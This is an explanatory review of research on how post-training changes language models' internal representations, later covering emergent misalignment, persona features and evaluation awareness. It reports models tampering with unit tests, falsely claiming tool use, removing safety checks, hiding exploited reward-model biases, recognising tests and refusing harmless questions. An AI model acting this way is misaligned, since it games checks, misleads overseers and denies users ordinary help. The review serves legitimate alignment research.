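Before training, they could also measure how strongly each feature's activation correlates with each reward among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. If the make-up of the reward decides which features change, these correlations should predict which features strengthen under each reward and not under the others. Ablation would provide a further check. For example, removing a feature linked to the format reward should reduce correct formatting but leave answer accuracy mostly unchanged.

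## Does post-training change what a model represents or how it answers?

A probe can sometimes separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly using a model's activations, even when the model answers "False" to nearly all of them. Post-training could improve such answers by changing how the model represents the statement or how later computation uses that representation. In the few public models with a checkpoint for every stage, most of the change in answers happens during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Much of that change, but not all, comes from how later computation uses the representation.

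### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, a forerunner of the elicitation theory that Lambert defends. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model, and the LIMA team collected just 1,000 prompts and responses.

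In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They found that task performance keeps improving with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law, and that suitable post-training helps a model use facts it did not learn in pretraining. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the superficial part of what alignment adds. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic text, but the models still did worse than fully aligned ones on school mathematics and truthfulness.

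Part of the problem is that "superficial" had no precise meaning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines it by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a target score. A pretrained model can reach strong performance, but often only with a program of megabytes to gigabytes, whereas less than a kilobyte is enough after post-training.

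All of this concerns behaviour, so it doesn't predict exactly what happens to activations. If the same pattern holds there, a probe fitted to the base model should still work on the post-trained one, and swapping the two models' representations of the same text should barely change the answer.

### Can a model recognise AI-written text?

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested both predictions on six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, so a wrong answer can't come from a forgotten fact. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock measured each model's preference as log P("KI") − log P("Mensch"), using its next-word probabilities for the German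 words for AI and human.

The score is d′ ("d prime"), a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The AUC is the chance that the model prefers "KI" more strongly for a random AI text than for a random human text. The function z converts a probability to the matching point on a standard normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives about −1. A negative d′ means that the model tends to prefer "KI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A general bias toward "human" can't cause this, because shifting every text equally leaves their ranking, and therefore d′, unchanged.

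Probes at two thirds of each model's depth separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The d′ for the models' own answers was mostly near zero, and often below it. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chats, above the probes' median, so the information that the models' answers left unused is largely ordinary vocabulary and style.

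Given the same plain prompt, post-trained models were less sensitive than their base models in 14 of 18 comparisons. On average, d′ fell by 0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A fall of that size would take a model from ranking 50 per cent of pairs correctly, which is chance, to about 40 per cent. Gemma 3 12B had a larger drop on the summaries, from 1.64 to 0.68, or from 88 to 68 per cent of pairs ranked correctly. The average drop was only 0.10 for the OLMo 2 models and 0.06 for the OLMo 3 models. The results also depended on the prompt's wording, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three prompts that Laubrock tried.

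Post-training also changed how strongly the models reacted when Laubrock told them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 per cent multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln 16 ≈ 2.77 for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. The post-trained models' preferences also varied more from text to text, so some of their larger rise is a general increase in confidence, much like the scaling of persona effects during DPO.

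### A judgement that post-training repaired

The authorship texts are confidential or under copyright, so Laubrock repeated the main tests on public data: pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Here post-training helped. Probes scored 4.54, the maximum for 748 pairs, in all six base models, but several base models answered badly. The table shows the d′ of the answers for models with a public SFT checkpoint:

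| Judgement | Model | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, summaries | OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Authorship, summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Authorship, newspaper | OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, chats | OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
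| Negated statements | OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

Nearly all the change, in either direction, happens during SFT. An exception is the conversational version of OLMo 3, whose score on the chats fell clearly only at the DPO stage, from −0.09 to −0.30. OLMo 3's base model already judged negated statements perfectly, and post-training made it slightly worse at this.

Laubrock also trained a probe on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and tested it on negated ones, which suggests what went wrong in the base models. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. It had apparently picked up a direction that represents whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly, with a d′ of 0.69 and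 3.05. SFT therefore did change the activations where the answer forms, even though a probe trained directly on negated statements scored the maximum both before and after it.

### Where in the network is the difference?

Model stitching runs the first layers of one checkpoint, then passes the residual stream unchanged to the remaining layers of another. This can work because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights.

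On the summaries, each hybrid scored closer to the checkpoint that supplied its lower layers. If SFT had changed only the last steps before the output, hybrids would instead behave like the checkpoint that supplied their upper layers. With 8 base layers under 24 SFT layers, Apertus scored 0.59, slightly above the base model's 0.43. With 8 SFT layers under 24 base layers, it scored −0.50, far below the SFT model's −0.04, so hybrids can behave unlike either checkpoint. Stitching identifies weights that can produce the difference, but an intact model may compute it elsewhere. For negated statements, the weights identified were mostly in layers 9 to 16 of 32.

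Laubrock then patched activations between checkpoints at chosen positions in the prompt. At layer 16, the SFT version of Apertus stayed at chance when given the base model's activations for the text. Giving it the base model's activations for the question and answer cue, which follow the text, raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. So by the middle of the network, the difference between the checkpoints is at the positions after the text. This resembles the earlier finding about chat-template tokens, although these prompts contained no template.

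Patching at layer 16 can't rule out an earlier role for the text, because information from it has already reached later positions by then. When Laubrock patched lower layers too, the text's own activations carried 22 to 46 per cent of the difference in Apertus up to layer 12, but none in OLMo 2. For negation, the SFT model's activations for the statement alone transferred 82 per cent of the repair at layer 12 in OLMo 2. They still transferred 75 per cent when the statement came before the question and they could not depend on the task. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement. In Apertus, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23 per cent of the repair.

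Taken as a claim about representations, the superficial alignment hypothesis thus fits the OLMo 2 results well for authorship but badly for negation. Even where it fits, "superficial" is a poor word for a change that depends on the early layers and can make a judgement much better or worse.

### Two thousand added labels

To test whether the training data set the direction of the change, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT mixture and added 1,994 judgements of news texts. In one version the authorship labels were correct, and in another they were random:

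| Test texts | d′ with correct labels | d′ with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training with correct labels made the model's answers much better on news and summaries but worse on chats, while the results of probes on the text's activations barely changed. The answers got worse on chats apparently because the cues differ by genre. A probe that separates human from AI news in the base model tends to rank human chats as more AI-like than AI chats. After training with correct labels, the model's answers on individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with that probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Training taught the model to use a signal it already represented, even on chats, where that signal is misleading.

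This may also explain why SFT repaired negation but not authorship. OLMo 2's full SFT mixture contains 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but Laubrock's search found none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. However, training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline that followed the official SFT, so the cause of that decline is still unknown. The experiment also used only SFT, so it can't show whether DPO or RLVR could redirect a judgement as easily.

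### Remembering what the prompt said

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a simpler test. The prompt assigns a one-word task to each of several names, adds distracting text, and then asks for the task of one name. At each training stage of OLMo 2 7B, they compared the model's answers with the output of a probe on the last token of the question. The base model failed 194 of 400 trials. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR, so SFT accounts for 136 of the total drop of 146.

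Probe accuracy also rose, from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, and then levelled off. This suggests that the representation itself changed, not only how the model uses it. But the probe is applied at the position where the model should already have retrieved the answer. If the model retrieves the right task more often, that task will be represented there more often, so the higher probe accuracy may result from better retrieval.

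The researchers also followed OLMo 3's RL-Zero model for code. Over 2,400 steps, its recall of one pair among ten fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe showed no trend. With 300 trials, the fall amounts to 24 answers, barely more than chance would explain. Another measurement from the same kind of training did find a decline in probe scores. A probe retrained at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792, and one fitted to the base model and then frozen fell to 0.714. The frozen probe fell further, which suggests that the encoding moved. This run is therefore not a safe basis for concluding that reinforcement learning damaged the answers and left the representation intact.

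### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, SFT and fully post-trained models, mainly from the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. To locate factual knowledge, they paired a true statement with a false one that differed only in its subject, such as a city. They patched activations from the true statement into the false one, one at a time, and measured how far the answer moved toward "TRUE". The resulting maps of important layers and positions were nearly the same before and after post-training. For Llama, the correlation between the base and Instruct maps was at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

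This result is weaker than it sounds, because the important positions were the subject, the object and the last token, which any model must use to judge such statements correctly. The method also traces where facts pass through the activations, which need not be where the weights store them. Patching activations from one model into the other was more informative. Base-model activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

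The direction that separates true from false statements barely changed. On six datasets, a probe trained on the Llama base model classified the Instruct model's activations with an accuracy within 4 percentage points of the Instruct model's own probe. Steering with either direction had nearly the same effect. The refusal direction did change. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made the Instruct model refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8 per cent.

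To explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence, Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which have large weights but hardly affect which token ranks highest. These neurons make the whole distribution over next tokens sharper or flatter, as the sampling temperature does. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so Du and colleagues concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference. But they compared only weights, and entropy neurons could still fire differently after training, as GPT-2's toxic neurons did after DPO.

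### Why a probe can mislead in both directions

A probe may find the right answer when the model gets it wrong, even if the model's logits still contain the information needed to find it. In a small example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, the right answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model's logits for the two answers are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the activations recovers Z every time, but Z can also be read from the second logit. They also trained classifiers on the final activations and on the logits of a small Pythia model late in pretraining. On the questions the model got wrong, the classifiers trained on activations did not clearly outperform those trained on logits.

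Probe accuracy can stay flat even when the encoding changes. If training rotates a direction, a new probe learns the rotated version and scores as well as before. Scores at the maximum also hide changes, and on the textbook summaries 89 per cent of Laubrock's probe scores for the text positions were already at that level. More sensitive tests do find differences. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) varied the number of labelled examples and found that truth probes made fewer errors on post-trained OLMo 3 models than on the base models at every training-set size. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the probe direction for test awareness differs between OLMo's base and SFT checkpoints but hardly changes afterwards.

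### How much belongs to SFT, and how much to DPO or RLVR?

Public checkpoints can show at which training stage a change appears, but they can't isolate its cause, because each stage changes both the data and the objective. For example, Karouzos and colleagues describe how the SFT stage of OLMo 3's conversational model starts from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, and how its DPO stage adds multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Du and colleagues' comparison separates the stages even less, because their SFT model for Llama comes from Tülu 3 and isn't an earlier version of Meta's Instruct model.

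The order of the stages also favours SFT. It runs first and cuts the failures from 194 to 58, leaving little for DPO and RLVR to fix. Their small effect in the pipeline therefore doesn't show how much they could have done if applied to the model before SFT.

Controlled experiments on factual recall suggest that reinforcement learning can do a great deal. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning, and tested them on facts that were absent from the training questions. These are the accuracies in per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

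| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| SFT | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| DPO | 30.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

After GRPO, the models succeeded within one or two attempts about as often as they had within 16 to 32 attempts before it. The gap between the models before and after training mostly closed when both had 256 attempts. The models could usually produce the facts before GRPO, so it seems to have changed their access to facts more than which facts they knew, though the study did not measure activations.

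Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts and tested it on common ones that it had failed to recall. GRPO recovered 10.1 per cent of them, while SFT on the given answers recovered 0.96 per cent. SFT on the model's own correct answers recovered 2.4 per cent when the set of answers was fixed and 9.6 per cent when the model kept generating new answers during training. New answers therefore mattered more than the reinforcement learning objective, as they did for forgetting.

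They also compared public Qwen2.5-32B models with their base model and found that post-training moved the activations for questions more than those for statements of the same facts. They take this as a sign that post-training changes how a model processes a question but leaves its knowledge unchanged. For the Instruct model, the average cosine similarity with the base was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements, which is a small difference to base that conclusion on.

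In the judgement and recall tasks that researchers have followed stage by stage, most of the measured change, including change in representation, happened during SFT. DPO added little, except in a few cases such as OLMo 3's judgements of chats. RLVR's share is the hardest to estimate. It did little at the end of these pipelines, but a similar algorithm greatly improved factual recall when recall was rewarded. The fall in effective rank in Tülu 3.1 indicates that RLVR does alter activations, even though it had little effect on these answers. Separating the effects of the objectives would take SFT, DPO and RLVR runs from one base model on the same judgement, with stitching and patching after each.

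## What happens to features for refusal, sycophancy, deception and test awareness?

Most rewards don't directly score whether a model refuses dangerous requests, flatters users (sycophancy), deceives them or recognises a test. Training can still change the features behind these properties if they affect which responses earn reward. Experiments show that narrow training can change these features, and in several cases researchers have confirmed a feature's role by intervening on it. But most of the internal measurements were made after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For reinforcement learning, the evidence comes mainly from what models write, including in their reasoning.

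### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. They then asked it 44 questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Models trained on wrong advice often suggested crimes or expressed malice, while models trained on correct advice did not.

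The team compared the models internally using a frozen SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of responses incoherent.

The strongest of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotes from morally dubious characters in web text. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Several of the others fire on sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The subtraction result is better evidence because the team had chosen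 the features for their effect on the original model.

No single feature explains the whole change. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. The toxic persona feature seems to respond early. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data.

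Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of whom would give bad advice. Strengthening those characters' features lowers the loss on the bad examples, but it also makes the model more likely to show the characters' other habits. The SAE comparison fits this account, but a frozen SAE from the base model can't show whether fine-tuning also added something new.

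Two later papers improve the controls. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, so the directions can't be a by-product of the misaligned training. It then compares their effects with those of random subspaces of the same size. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same field. If a feature for medical vocabulary rises by 0.5 after training on bad health advice and by 0.4 after training on good advice, only the difference of 0.1 is counted as an effect of the advice being bad.

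### Rewarding wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one of four fields. Misalignment spread to other subjects, and spread further in a version of the model without safety training. In the SFT experiments on GPT-4o, safety training had made little difference. This may be because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already samples, so the model's starting behaviour matters more.

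A reward carries much less information than a set of written answers, so the researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify and may use a representation the model already has. The trained models sometimes referred to characters such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their reasoning, which fits the persona explanation but is evidence from text, not from internal features. The team did not repeat the SAE comparison on the o3-mini models, so it is unknown whether the same kind of feature grew stronger in them.

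### Does rewarded cheating spread?

Reward hacking is a more realistic case, because developers can reward it by accident. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that learned to tamper with unit tests because its grader didn't detect the tampering. By the end of training, it cheated about 80 per cent of the time, while a model trained with a stricter grader almost never did. Neither model gave misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but the cheating model more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks in simulated tasks.

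The internal evidence again comes from SFT. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on unit tests made its toxic persona feature more active than in a model trained on honest solutions, but less active than after training on bad advice. Two other features that stood out after the training on cheating fire on descriptions of deception and of crimes. Adding either feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it more likely to make false claims about tools, remove safety checks and invent facts. These features can therefore cause such behaviour, but showing that training on cheating leads to wider misbehaviour through them would require suppressing them in the model that learned to cheat.

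Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that a model that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments also became misaligned more broadly. The evidence for this broader misalignment is behavioural, from evaluations such as questions about the model's goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple open-source environment, with four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, reduced the spread of misalignment.

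In the same paper, first fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents did not prevent the spread, even though tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended belief. Documents could steer what the model learned from reinforcement learning when they taught a new association, but not when they had to override an old one. This suggests that the link between cheating and other misconduct exists before reinforcement learning starts, as the persona explanation would predict, but the study measured only behaviour.

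In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They extracted activation directions for judging whether code is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and reasoning about the gap between the two. The models developed this ability before sustained cheating began, and ablating its directions reduced cheating. Across checkpoints, the ability also correlated with misalignment outside coding. The ablation supports a causal role in cheating, but the correlation with wider misalignment could arise simply because both increase as training proceeds.

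Rewarded habits can also spread to unrewarded behaviour in less alarming ways. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent and began sending duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. SAE features revealed both patterns, and keyword searches confirmed them. This evidence describes the agent's writing but doesn't identify an internal cause.

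### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors as a way to measure traits such as sycophancy. They prompt a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, and subtract the average activations:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour barely emerged even by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the model after SFT, DPO and RLVR, so post-training had not replaced the old directions with unrelated ones.

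The team also found that DPO suppressed the evil and sycophantic traits most, while SFT suppressed only impoliteness and RLVR added little. A trait was suppressed if adding the same vector at the same relative strength raised the trait score less than before. For example, if the vector raised a judge's score by 60 points after SFT and 30 points after DPO, DPO would have halved the effect. The experiment measures how strongly later layers respond to a direction, not how active that direction is in ordinary use. The result resembles the toxicity experiments, in which DPO left the toxic neurons intact but reduced their effect.

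Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a model's default character instead of single traits in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activation for each role. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it responds as itself minus the average over the roles. It lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

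Interventions support the label, since moving the models toward the assistant end made jailbreaks that rely on playing a character less effective. The researchers also set a minimum for the activation's component along the axis and raised it to that minimum whenever it fell below. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering benchmark scores, though they chose the best settings using the same kinds of test.

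Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training creates the axis by extracting it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base models. When prompted with "My job is to", the steered base models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. The direction therefore already had a related effect before post-training, and its association with being an AI probably came later. The experiment compares only base and finished models, so it can't show whether SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning added that association.

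### When does test awareness appear?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make the test less informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measures this recognition with 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model is talking to a real user or an evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two versions gives a direction. In all six open models tested, this direction separated benchmark prompts from ordinary user prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

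In Olmo 3, the direction already worked in the base model and separated the prompts better after SFT. SFT rotated it by about 44 degrees in the 7B model and 34 degrees in the 32B model, while DPO and RLVR together rotated it by less than 4 degrees. Part of the change at SFT may come from the chat format, because the probe reads the last token of the formatted prompt and the base model may not have learned what that token means.

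The researchers also had a judge model check how often responses mentioned a possible test:

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Nearly all the post-trained models' mentions were weak or ambiguous. The direction also barely predicted which prompts would lead to a mention, with correlations mostly no better than for random directions. Steering along it did increase mentions, so it can affect what the model writes. According to the paper's abstract, the effect of steering grew at every training stage, but this was true only of the smaller model. In the larger one, steering worked best before post-training.

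*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measures how often the model's written reasoning on 444 safety prompts mentions a possible test. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2 per cent of the reasoning texts did. The rate rose with SFT, dropped sharply after DPO, then rose by about half during RLVR. The first increase probably comes from the SFT data. On 6,735 safety prompts in both the SFT and DPO data, 21 per cent of the SFT responses mention a test, compared with 8 per cent of the chosen DPO responses and 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones.

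The drop at DPO is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that it happened because 8 per cent is lower than the rate the model had learned from SFT. But a reader commenting on their post pointed out that the loss depends on the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. Mentions are more common in chosen responses, so DPO should increase them. Some other property of the responses may have caused the drop, or DPO may have made both responses in many pairs less likely.

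In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report a similar increase during reinforcement learning. They examined part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model identified the test as a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although training included no alignment environments. Reasoning about graders and oversight also increased in capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain this, since the increase also occurred in a task where its length stayed about the same.

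The researchers found no misaligned persona in this model, and successful cheating stayed rare during its training. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model reason more about how developers grade it without giving it the persona that Wang and colleagues found. But this evidence comes from the model's written reasoning. In one later comparison, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of responses after further training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Measuring a well-tested internal feature before and after that training would help distinguish the two.

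The pattern also appears in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, as well as in the OpenAI and Olmo models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, quotes the model's system card, which reports that spoken awareness of tests increased during training. This too is evidence about the model's output, not about a feature.

### Refusals and other quirks that survive later training

There is less evidence about refusal from model internals. Du, Li and colleagues found that post-training changed the refusal direction much more than the truth direction, but they compared whole training pipelines, so their result doesn't separate the effects of each stage. Behavioural evidence separates the stages better. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines how Tülu 3 picks up accidental patterns from its SFT data. The data contain several refusals to give details of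 the iPhone 13, and the trained model refuses harmless questions about that phone.

In another case, about 250 training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true claims, the false denials became less common. This confirms that the training data was a cause of the false denials, but the team did not look for the feature responsible.

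To follow such quirks through later training stages, they measured how often a behaviour occurs with its trigger and subtracted how often it occurs without the trigger. If 70 per cent of questions in Malay get a very short answer, compared with 10 per cent of the same questions in English, the quirk has a strength of 60 percentage points. They tracked three quirks in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3: short answers in Malay and Indonesian, code without an introduction, and a style of mathematical solution triggered by long, elaborate questions. DPO and RLVR removed none of these quirks, but strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict.

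A quirk can persist through reinforcement learning even if it lowers the reward. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets combines LaTeX formatting with calls to a Python library that the model can't run. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems made the model use the library 50 per cent more often and invent the library's output, which lowered accuracy. The model still did this after RLVR on mathematics, perhaps because few training problems triggered the behaviour.

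An informal forum analysis also offers minor evidence about concealment. It followed four SAE features through the training of a Llama 3.3 70B model that was taught to exploit a reward model's biases and hide it. After DPO had taught the model to exploit the biases, two features linked to deflecting questions showed almost no difference between concealing and confessing responses. After adversarial training to resist interrogation, the difference was 0.040 for one feature and 0.012 for the other. That stage trained concealment directly, so the result doesn't show that an unrelated reward creates deception features. The analysis covered one model and included no steering or ablation.

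### Does a feature's label describe its function?

The passages used to label a feature may not show what it does in the model. A "deception" feature that fires on stories about liars might help the model understand a story, tell a lie, or both. One feature on Wang and colleagues' list was labelled as miscellaneous fiction and narration, but steering with it made GPT-4o misaligned.

The toxic persona feature's name is better justified, because steering with it produces a comically evil character and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. But it doesn't detect all misalignment. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers, some of the resulting models gave incoherent and sometimes harmful responses, yet the feature hardly became more active, so a developer monitoring only this feature would have missed the change.

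Labels for test awareness have a similar problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested ordinary probes on prompts from real use written in the style of a benchmark. The probes had learned the format, so they classified more than 94 per cent of these prompts as tests at every layer and tended to miss tests written in a casual style. Probes trained on pairs that separate format from purpose did better. The Olmo 3 direction also comes from matched pairs, but the researchers checked it on benchmark and user prompts that differ in style and length, so format may still have affected its score.

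Steering doesn't completely solve the problem. The Olmo 3 test-awareness direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it could just introduce the topic of evaluation. A stronger experiment would check whether the direction responds to realistic tests that don't mention evaluation, and whether ablating it changes how the model behaves in them. Researchers would also need to repeat these checks at each training stage, because a direction can acquire new associations, as the assistant axis apparently did between the base model and the finished assistant.
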